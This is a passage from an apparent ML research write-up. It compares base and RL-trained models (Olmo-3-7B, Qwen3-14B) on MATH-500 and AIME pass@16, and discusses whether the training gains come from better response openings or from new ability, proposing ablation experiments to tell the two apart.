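|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 61.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 24.9 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

In Qwen3-14B, a two-token opening raised pass@16 by 18 to 24 points. A base model with an ordinary prompt can therefore look much less capable than it is, and a trained model that beats it on pass@k may still have learned nothing new. A fair comparison gives the base model its best opening. In that comparison, Ai2's trained Olmo model still scores 12 and 13 points higher on the two AIME exams. This suggests that training did more than teach the model a better opening, although the gap might close with several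 hundred attempts instead of 16.

The fact that a leading direction has rank 1 doesn't settle the dispute, because a rank-1 change to every matrix of Qwen3-8B contains 2.7 million numbers, which leaves plenty of room for new content. The rewards limit new content more tightly. In Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs, the checker graded 512 answers at each of 300 steps, and each grade carried at most one bit of information, for a total of at most about 19 kilobytes. That limit applies to updates of any rank, so it doesn't distinguish the leading component from the rest.

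Switching the direction on and off is a more useful way to find out what it does. One experiment would apply the leading components only while the model writes its first 20 tokens, and another only afterwards. If the first experiment kept the whole gain and the second produced none of it, the components would work by choosing how the response opens. Running both experiments on AIME would matter more than running them on MATH-500, where the opening is already known to be enough to produce the gain.

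Evidence for a new ability would require problems that the base model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts, even with its best opening, but solves regularly once the leading components are added. If only the fully trained model could solve them, the new ability would depend on the rest of the update, which the substitution test leaves out.
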